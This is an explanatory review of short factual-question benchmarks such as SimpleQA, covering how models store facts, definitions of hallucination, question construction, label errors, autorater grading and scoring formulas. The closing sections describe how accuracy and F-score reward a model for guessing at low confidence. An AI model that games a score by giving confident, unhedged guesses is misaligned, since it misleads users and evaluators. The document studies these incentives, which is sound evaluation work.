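# Short factual question benchmarks for AI models: what they show about stored knowledge, hallucination and progress

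## Stored facts, hallucination and the short-question test

Short factual question benchmarks test a language model with brief questions that each have one correct answer, and the model has no search engine or documents to consult. SimpleQA, which the AI company OpenAI released in October 2024, soon became the standard example. One of its 4,326 questions asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted. The answer is KVOS-TV in Bellingham, Washington, which broadcast the show mainly to viewers around Vancouver.

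A model asked such a question can name KVOS-TV, name another station, or say that it does not know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, sorts these responses into three grades. A response is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way. It is "not attempted" if it leaves out all or part of the reference answer without contradicting it. Both "I don't know" and advice to look the answer up online are graded "not attempted". Declining to answer is generally called abstention.

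A count of right answers doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. When Wei and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA, it answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and abstained on 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and abstained on 35.0%. Which model serves a user better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm that user.

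### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next in the text slightly more probable. This training also builds links between facts, although nobody enters them directly, because such links help the network predict text. For example, a sentence about the premiere of *To Serve and Protect* is easier to predict if the weights already link the show to KVOS-TV. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents.

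Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed the process step by step. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, and resumed training with added passages about invented subjects the model could not have seen before, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They inserted some passages ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase, and others only once. Throughout, they measured the probability the model assigned to the missing words in test sentences about these subjects.

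The probability jumped right after each encounter, then sank as training moved on to other text. On this account, a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains, each of which partly fades. Word-for-word repetition produced larger jumps than paraphrase but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more per encounter than a 1-billion-parameter one, but a model gained no more at a later stage of training than at an earlier one. More training text therefore seems to help mainly because it repeats the same facts more often and adds new ones.

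This makes rare facts harder to learn. When a fact appears on thousands of web pages, the model tends to encounter it again before the last gain has faded, whereas most of the gain from a fact on only three pages may be gone by the next encounter. Chang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, but their models were small by current standards, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The general pattern agrees with others' measurements of finished models. Earlier studies gathered in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about a person, place or thing correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention it.

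*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a small share of knowledge appears over and over and most appears infrequently. Researchers call the frequent part the head and the rest the tail, and a fact that appears rarely in training text is a long-tail fact. Larger models do better on both, but the gap between head and tail persists, according to the literature reviewed in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the KVOS-TV question as its example of a long-tail fact.

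A model may store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest models tested could reproduce nearly all of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the original surrounding text, but often failed on direct questions about the same facts, especially the rarer ones. The paper calls storing a fact "encoding" and retrieving it in another form "recall". A wrong answer about KVOS-TV is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model never stored the fact.

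### Memory, documents and search

Answering from memory is only one use of these models. A user may paste in a contract and ask about its termination terms, and the model then has to read the contract correctly and keep to the text. If the model has a search tool, it has to write a sensible query, pick out the relevant page and combine what it finds.

Skill at answering from memory does not guarantee skill at answering with search or from a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite from Google that tests these skills separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of the questions correctly from memory, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini only 16.0%. On the questions that allowed search, GPT-5 mini scored higher, with 67.9% against 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led again on the tasks with a supplied document, 74.2% to 58.3%. Each test has its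 own questions, so percentages from different tests should not be subtracted from one another, but the change in the models' order is still informative.

Search also makes the short-question tests trivial. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report near-perfect results on their version of SimpleQA when models may use tools, and they advise using it only to test parametric knowledge. An obvious objection is that if a model can look up KVOS-TV in a second or two, it may not matter whether the station's name is in the weights.

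Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give two reasons why stored knowledge helps a model that can search. A model that knows more needs fewer searches, which take time and money. It is also likely to search better, since a model, like a person, will have trouble writing a query about an acronym it cannot interpret. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs some indication of where its knowledge ends to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that conflicts with what it has stored. These are good reasons to expect a link between stored knowledge and performance with tools, but the strength of that link has to be measured.

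### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, in its plain sense, is a false statement presented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were specific, plausible and given without any sign of doubt, but the correct date is in autumn.

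Authors define "hallucination" differently, which affects what a test result means. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the announcement of the benchmark, applies the word both to false outputs and to "answers unsubstantiated by evidence". This definition combines being wrong about the world with lacking support in a source, though an answer can have either problem without the other.

The source-based definition of hallucination is the older one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that machine translation researchers first used the term for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part happened to be true. The word came to mean a factual error only when models began to answer questions without a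 source. The paper illustrates the conflict between these definitions with a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true, so it is not a hallucination by the question-answering standard, but it is one by the summarisation standard because it contradicts the passage.

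To fix this, they propose that every evaluation state what it takes as the truth and which source prevails when sources conflict. This is straightforward for a test like SimpleQA, because it judges answers against facts about the world, as represented by one reference answer per question, and there is no source text to contradict.

Most researchers agree that an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the text the model was given, but they define "extrinsic" hallucination in different ways. The term originally described a statement that nobody could check against that text, whether true or false. Yona and colleagues use it for false claims about the real world, which short-question tests can detect. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for claims inconsistent with the model's training data.

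Bang and colleagues conclude from this that factual error and hallucination are separate problems. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks, late in 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. The model answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. Now suppose a supplied document puts the 2024 Games in the wrong city and the user asks what the document states. A model that replies "Paris" has hallucinated, even though Paris did host the Games.

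The distinction is useful in practice because the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain stops it from inventing answers but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying current documents corrects outdated facts. However, outsiders can seldom check an answer against a leading model's training data, because they rarely have access to it. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The disagreement also matters less for SimpleQA, because Wei and colleagues admitted only questions that were answerable by the end of 2023 and whose answers should not change. This removes most cases like the Olympic one, leaving mainly those in which a model repeats an error from its training text.

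Sources also disagree about whether a wrong answer must be confident to count as a hallucination. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the term for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification. A wrong answer with a suitable warning would then be a hypothesis for the user to check. Kalai and colleagues similarly write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". SimpleQA's grading does not make this distinction. One of its sample questions asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). A response that gives Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is graded incorrect, as it would be without the hedge.

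In the narrower sense of hallucination, the share of incorrect answers is only a rough upper limit, since it includes guesses that the model marked as guesses. The strict rule is still sensible, because if hedging were enough to avoid an incorrect grade, a model could hedge every answer. Yona and colleagues concede that uniform hedging would give the user no information.

### From TriviaQA to AA-Omniscience

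Researchers were asking models factual questions long before SimpleQA. Two standard collections were TriviaQA, from 2017, and Natural Questions, from 2019, which drew on queries people typed into Google. Yona and colleagues class both as tests of head knowledge, meaning widely known facts, which helps explain why models came to answer nearly all such questions as they grew. The scores of strong models bunched together near the top, which is called saturation. Wei and colleagues judged both collections good for their time but too easy for the models of 2024.

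SimpleQA, the replacement, was designed to be difficult. It includes only questions that at least one of several OpenAI models got wrong. GPT-4o scored 38.2%, which left ample room for improvement. Three more tests followed in 2025. SimpleQA Verified, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is a cleaned selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. FACTS Parametric, the memory test in the Google suite, has 2,104 questions that reflect the interests of real users and have answers in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and subtracts points for wrong answers.

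Scores have climbed quickly since. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and presented the rise as an improvement in factuality. Whether such a result shows better factuality depends on three questions.

The scores measure stored knowledge imperfectly. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, and Calderon and colleagues show that a model can fail to give a fact it has stored.

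Short factual questions may not show how often a model hallucinates in other tasks, because its errors on isolated questions about obscure facts may not resemble its errors when it writes a long report or summarizes someone else's. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that give accurate short answers also give accurate long ones.

Rising scores can have several causes. Haas and colleagues built their version of SimpleQA partly because flaws in the original made it hard to tell better recall from adaptation to the test's quirks. Where models have really improved, Yona and colleagues argue that most of the gain so far has come from holding more facts, and little from getting better at separating what they know from what they don't.

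## How the questions and reference answers are made

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write the questions in SimpleQA. Each trainer supplied a question, a reference answer and a link to a page that supported the answer. Each question had to have only one defensible answer so that responses could be graded reliably. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right. They had to ask for the city or the company instead. The answer also could not change over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season.

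The trainer then graded four responses from OpenAI models. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a new question. Wei and colleagues report that all four responses came from versions of GPT-4 for most of the process. Towards the end, they replaced one version with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that slightly easier questions could qualify, which made the test more informative about small models.

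One wrong response in four is a fairly loose requirement. Suppose GPT-4 answers a question correctly 80% of the time and wrongly the other 20%. If the four responses are independent, the chance that all four are correct is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the question has a 59% chance of qualifying. SimpleQA can therefore contain many facts that GPT-4 usually got right. The rule also excluded some facts that GPT-4 did not know, because a question failed if GPT-4 abstained all four times. It favoured questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly over those it declined to answer, which may partly explain why GPT-4o abstained on only 1.0% of SimpleQA.

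### Checking the answers

A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI dropped a question if a ChatGPT-based classifier found that the two answers differed, or if the second trainer thought the answer was open to dispute or likely to change. The trainers' sources also had to include at least two different websites. Of the 4,326 remaining questions, 32.8% have a date as the answer, 24.1% a person, 15.3% a number, 9.9% a place and 18.0% something else.

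Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, compared with 410 for Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopedias. Two trainers who agreed on an answer may have read the same article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The second website adds evidence only if its information was not copied from Wikipedia.

To estimate how many faults remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions drawn at random. The automatic grader marked 56 answers as wrong, and Wei and colleagues read all 56. Fifteen were mistakes by the grader. In seven cases the trainer had answered incompletely, and in six they had contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, so the published estimate is that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or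 flying. In other cases reputable sources disagreed, as they do on when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A few questions had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The true figure is probably higher than 3%. The check could reveal a fault only when the third trainer gave a different answer, so an error in a Wikipedia article that all three had read would have gone unnoticed. The estimate also assumes that the grader never marked a wrong answer correct.

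### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by cutting SimpleQA to less than a quarter of its size, and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each step. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) and attempted accuracy (right answers as a share of the questions the model tried). Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever abstains, so its F-score is nearly equal to its accuracy.

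| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
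| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Give acceptable ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that the filter models all solved | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first three cuts dealt with repetition. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, 2.7% of the benchmark. It also had eight questions about the codes of Indian regional transport offices and seven about which episode of *South Park* contained a given event. Haas and colleagues suspect that such clusters often came from a single trainer whose incentives were badly designed. They found the clusters by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning, and then the questions' wording. From the Colombian cluster, they kept a question about Tipacoque and dropped others about Motavita and Turbo.

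Clusters like this give narrow knowledge too much weight. A model that learned the founding dates of Colombian towns from one good list could gain up to 2.7 points on SimpleQA, as much as from learning 119 unrelated facts. The repetition made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score changed by less than a point over the three cuts.

Haas and colleagues next removed 809 questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had restricted AI use of their pages through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all let publishers refuse certain AI uses this way. They removed these questions because an obscure fact may appear on only a handful of sites. The removal changed the difficulty very little, since the scores before and after imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered roughly 53% of the removed questions correctly, close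 to its result on the rest. Perhaps the same facts appear on other sites, or the pages entered its training data before the publishers restricted them.

Balancing reduced dates from about a third of the answers to 22% and raised places from 10% to 15%. In Haas and colleagues' final set, the largest topics are politics (18%), science and technology (16%) and art (15%).

The search for conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions, or 12%, about four times the published error rate. That 12% may include questions whose SimpleQA reference answers were right, because Haas and colleagues discarded any question whose sources they could not reconcile. Their earlier steps had also favoured questions that models got wrong, which raises the share of faulty questions, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

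Keeping only the questions that models fail can more than double the share of faulty ones. Suppose 3% of the questions in a pool are faulty, and the models used as a filter all fail on every faulty question but on only 40% of the sound ones. Then about 7% of the questions they all fail are faulty (3 in 41.8). Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar pattern in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the model used to filter out easy items, the less these people had agreed on the items that remained. Those items may have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which.

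Cleaning made SimpleQA easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 54.0% after the balancing step to 58.4% after Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges. The ranges changed the grading and removed no questions, and they account for 1.9 points of the rise. Haas and colleagues then made the test harder again by discarding 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 55.6%. It would have fallen to about 55.4% if the model had known all 73 answers, so nearly the whole fall comes from removing questions it could answer.

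### Questions that models write or select

Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, instead of human writers to produce the questions in AA-Omniscience. The agent takes facts from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation, turns them into questions, and then revises and filters the questions. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many answers, into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is about the document rather than its subject.

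The 42 topics fall into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly because together they account for 44% of US wages. A score on AA-Omniscience therefore reflects professional knowledge more than a score on SimpleQA does, where a question about *South Park* counts as much as one about chemistry.

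Automation reduces the work of adding topics and replacing old questions. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has already dropped questions that had become too easy. But the method depends heavily on GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's way of phrasing questions might suit other models in the GPT-5 family, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. They also don't estimate how many reference answers are wrong, whereas the estimate for SimpleQA is 3%.

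FACTS Parametric draws on users' real interests. Because popular subjects are easy for models, Cheng and colleagues chose the least frequent topics among the eligible questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question using a search tool, and the team kept the questions for which a Wikipedia page supported the draft. Five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) then answered from memory, and the team dropped any question for which a model's answer matched the draft. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer against the web, correcting some and discarding any for which they could not find a supporting Wikipedia page. The team published half of the final questions and kept the rest private.

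*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined machine writing with human checking. A language model wrote 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from texts such as Wikipedia articles. The team at Alibaba then dropped every question that GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus all answered correctly, which left about 6,310. Automatic checks, some using web search, removed another 2,840. Two people then researched each remaining question separately, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has about 3,000 questions on six broad topics with 99 subtopics.

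The balance of topics in a benchmark can affect how models rank, as results on Chinese SimpleQA show. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best overall F-score, 67.9%, ahead of the Chinese model Doubao-pro-32k with 65.3%. On Chinese culture, however, Doubao led by 61.8% to 45.7%. That topic accounts for 323 of the 3,000 questions, or 11%. By a rough calculation from the topic scores, Doubao would have overtaken o1-preview if the share had been a little over a fifth. Either share would be reasonable for a test of Chinese knowledge.

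### What a score on hard questions measures

All of these benchmarks favour questions that some model failed. This helps prevent saturation, but it also means that the scores don't estimate how much a model knows in general. For example, GPT-4o's 38.2% on SimpleQA does not mean that it knows 38% of facts or gets 62% of ordinary factual questions wrong.

Chinese SimpleQA allows a rough estimate of the gap, because He and colleagues published the number of questions they discarded as too easy. GPT-4o answered 59.3% of the final questions correctly. It was also one of the four models used to filter the questions, and a question was discarded only if all four answered it correctly, so GPT-4o had answered all of the roughly 3,690 discarded questions correctly. If it had also scored 59.3% on the other 6,310, its accuracy on the original 10,000 would have been about 74%. By this estimate, the difficulty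 filter alone lowered its score by about 15 points. The original pool was not a random sample of facts either.

A stricter filter also does not reliably produce a harder test. FACTS Parametric required five models to fail, whereas SimpleQA required only one wrong response in four. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% on FACTS Parametric and about 55% on SimpleQA. Difficulty also depends on how strong the filter models are and where the questions come from.

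### The penalty for filter models and their relatives

Filtering also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why this happens in tests that keep questions few models solve. If a panel has four models and a question is kept when fewer than half of them solve it, model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. The question then stays if A fails, because only one model has solved it, and is removed if A succeeds, because two have. A's effect on the selection can therefore never raise its own score on the final test. This holds for any panel and threshold, as long as the answers used to select the questions also count towards the score.

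The penalty is smaller when the panel is larger. In Li's simulations with the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, a model lost 4.07 points when it was one of eight on the panel and only 0.39 when it was one of 96. With a panel of eight, models still lost 1.24 points when Li scored them on a differently worded version of the coding tasks, using answers that had played no part in the selection.

Related models can also lose points. Li found that filling half of an eight-model panel with members of one family lowered the scores of that family's other models by 0.66 points on average. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, tested this more directly. For each of the five companies whose models helped select its questions, it rescored the models on questions that had qualified without that company's vote. Grammar scores rose materially for models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, even when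 the model that had voted was left out. Phang and colleagues had found a similar effect with earlier models. When the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

SimpleQA was open to this problem because GPT-4 helped choose its questions. As a sanity check, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models, which also scored low, with 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the questions are hard for models in general, but it doesn't rule out a handicap of a few points for GPT-4o.

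SimpleQA Verified added a second filter. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, or reduced the number of questions on a topic or with a given answer type, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. If this penalised those three models and related ones, they should score lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, while unrelated models should score the same or higher.

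| Model | Change in F-score from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified, in points | Link to the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.4 | later model from the same family as Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | −4.0 | later model from the same family as Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| GPT-4o | −3.5 | filter model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.4 | successor of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.5 | later model from the same family as Gemini 2.0 Flash |
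| DeepSeek R1 | +1.4 | none |
| o4-mini | +2.9 | same company as GPT-4o |

Only the changes for the two Claude models, GPT-4o and o4-mini are statistically significant. Haas and colleagues used the same grading model for both versions, so a change of grader cannot explain them. The three models whose scores fell significantly are one filter model and two relatives of another, as we would expect from the penalty. Cleaner reference answers should help every model, which may be why the scores of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models rose slightly.

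That explanation is an inference, and the Gemini results fit it poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also used in the filtering, but the scores of related models barely changed. Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and answer types, which could have helped o4-mini or hurt the Claude models regardless of the filtering. The Claude models' frequent abstentions are a less likely cause, since GPT-5 mini abstained almost as often and its score rose by 1.1 points. Repeating the selection three times, leaving out a different filter model's answers each time, would test the explanation properly. Until then, a gap of three or four points between GPT-4o or a Claude 4 model and a model outside these families is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

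Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in FACTS Parametric by filtering with open-weight models and comparing proprietary ones. This removes the penalty for a model's own vote, but a proprietary model may still share training data, and therefore gaps in knowledge, with an open-weight model from the same company. The benchmark also included only questions for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had found an answer with search. The human checks limit the damage from its mistakes but cannot restore good questions that it failed to answer.

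### When label errors matter

A 3% share of faulty questions has little effect on scores when models answer about half the questions correctly. For example, a model that knows the answer to 50% of SimpleQA but receives no credit on any faulty question would score 48.5%. Faulty questions would account for at most 3 of its 51.5 misses per 100 questions, or about 6%. They would almost certainly not change the ranking of two models 10 points apart.

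These faults account for a larger share of a model's misses as its score rises. At a score of 91%, a model misses 9 questions in 100, and faulty questions may account for a third of those misses. At 95% they may account for three-fifths, and at 97% for all of them. A rise from 94% to 97% would appear to halve a model's errors, although it might have eliminated all the real ones. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce wrong reference answers or guess which of several right answers the trainers had written down.

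SimpleQA has already produced scores in this range. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the startup Oumi tested Google's search summaries on all 4,326 questions for the *New York Times*. The summaries, which draw on web pages, were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information. It does, but if the 3% estimate is right, faulty questions account for at most a fifth of the misses with Gemini 2 and a third of those with Gemini 3. If as many as 9% of the questions were faulty, they could account for all the misses with Gemini 3. The 12% that Haas and colleagues removed for conflicting sources doesn't show that the rate is that high, but it makes the original estimate too uncertain to settle the dispute.

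## How answers are graded and turned into a score

A faulty reference answer or a grading mistake can cause a correct response to be marked wrong. One run of SimpleQA produces 4,326 responses, too many for people to read every time a company tests a model, so OpenAI uses another language model, which researchers call an autorater, to grade them.

The autorater receives the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a long prompt with rules and worked examples. It returns one letter, which stands for correct, incorrect or not attempted. Many of the examples are about the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. A response that gives only "Malia" is graded incorrect. One that gives Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter's name is graded not attempted, presumably because it doesn't imply that Malia is an only child. Misspelt names, missing surnames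 and omitted units don't affect the grade.

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses for each of the three grades and disagreed with the automated grader on two of the 300. They did not study its performance formally, and two mistakes in 300 are compatible with a true error rate of 2%. In OpenAI's quality check, the grader wrongly failed 15 of the third trainer's 1,000 answers. Those 15 were 1.5% of all the answers but over a quarter of the ones it marked wrong. Grading mistakes, like faulty reference answers, therefore matter most in the scores of models that are nearly always right.

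### Hedges, lists and approximate numbers

To find answers that were hard for the autorater to grade, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models, had the original autorater grade each one ten times with a high degree of randomness, and read those whose grades varied most.

Some of these answers were right but contained more than the question asked for. One question asks who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model answered "Sri Prakasa", which matches the reference answer, but added that he served until May 1950. The revised prompt for SimpleQA Verified has the autorater judge only the part that answers the question, unless the rest contradicts the reference answer.

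Other responses denied that an answer exists. Asked how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number. The reference answer is 7. The reply could be read as an abstention or as a false claim about the show. Haas and colleagues added examples of such replies to the autorater's prompt so that it would consistently grade them "not attempted". This grade is lenient, since a user who believed the reply would be misinformed.

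The two prompts also treat lists of guesses differently. Suppose a model answers that Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. This is incorrect under the original prompt but not attempted under the revised one, unless the model goes on to settle on one pair, which the autorater then grades. Neither prompt gives credit for a list that merely includes the right answer, but a score that subtracts points for wrong answers would penalize the list only under the original prompt. Doubt about a single answer still makes no difference, so "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct.

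For numbers, the original rule required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. With a reference answer of 120,000, the autorater should accept 115,000 and 124,000 but reject 113,000. However, a round number doesn't show how many of its digits are significant. The reference answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913 is 200, and one model answered 180. That is correct if only the first digit of 200 is significant, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if all three digits are. One example in the prompt also broke the rule by accepting 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73.

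The rule was also very strict when the reference answer was an unrounded figure. A model that answered 2,111,532 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 failed because the reference answer is 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an acceptable range written into each reference answer, which is wider or narrower depending on the kind of number.

| Kind of reference answer | Accepted margin | Number of questions |
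|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and errors in the data | Left out of the scheme | 16 |

The ranges added 1.9 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, equivalent to about 20 answers. The ranges are conventions, and some are debatable. An answer about Edinburgh Castle can be off by 100,000 visitors, while a 1% margin around 200 stars would still exclude 180. Even so, a model that misses the castle's figure by 46 visitors has clearly stored something about it and should get credit on a test of stored knowledge.

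AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. For example, if the energy content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct. The grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues published is inconsistent. With a reference answer of 100 million dollars, "100.2 million" counts as correct, but with a reference answer of 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. They chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the autorater because its grades agreed with human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. The current edition uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A new autorater can slightly change a model's score even if the model itself has not changed.

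### From grades to a score

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted. For AA-Omniscience, n also includes partially correct answers. Benchmarks combine these three counts in several ways, which differ in how high a model's chance of being right must be before answering one more question improves its expected score. The last column of the table gives this threshold.

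| Score | Formula | Guess when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + n) | 0 |
| Attempted accuracy | c / (c + i) | The current attempted accuracy |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | Half the current F-score |
| Net score | (c − i) / (c + i + n) | 50% |
| Score with penalty p per wrong answer | (c − p × i) / (c + i + n) | p / (1 + p) |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i / (i + n) | Never |

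Accuracy gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Attempted accuracy, which counts only the questions a model answers, can instead reward leaving questions blank. A model that answers one question correctly and leaves the other 4,325 blank scores 100%.

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out to 2c / (2c + 2i + n). The denominator is the number of questions (c + i + n) plus the number of attempts (c + i). Suppose a model has left a question blank but would have a chance q of answering it correctly. Answering adds one attempt, so the denominator rises by 1. The numerator rises by 2 if the answer is right and stays the same if it is wrong, so it rises by 2q on average. A fraction increases when the amount added to its numerator, divided by the amount added to its denominator, is larger than the fraction itself.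 Guessing therefore raises the expected F-score when 2q is greater than the current F-score, F, which means q must be greater than F/2.

Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, prove in their appendix that guessing improves a model's expected F-score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. This is true but greatly understates the incentive, because the actual threshold is half the model's current F-score, which can never exceed 50%. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA, so any guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. For Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold was 4.1%. It would have gained on average by guessing a year even if it could only narrow the date to a 20-year span, which gives about a 5% chance of being right.

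The half-of-F rule is older than these benchmarks. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved it in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) for programs that decide whether a label applies to an item, such as a subject heading to a medical article. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 score by applying every label whose probability is at least half of that best score. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result in a few lines of calculus. The denominator of F1 includes the number of items that really deserve the label, where SimpleQA's F-score uses the number of questions. Both numbers are fixed before the program or model chooses, so the proof also applies to SimpleQA's F-score.

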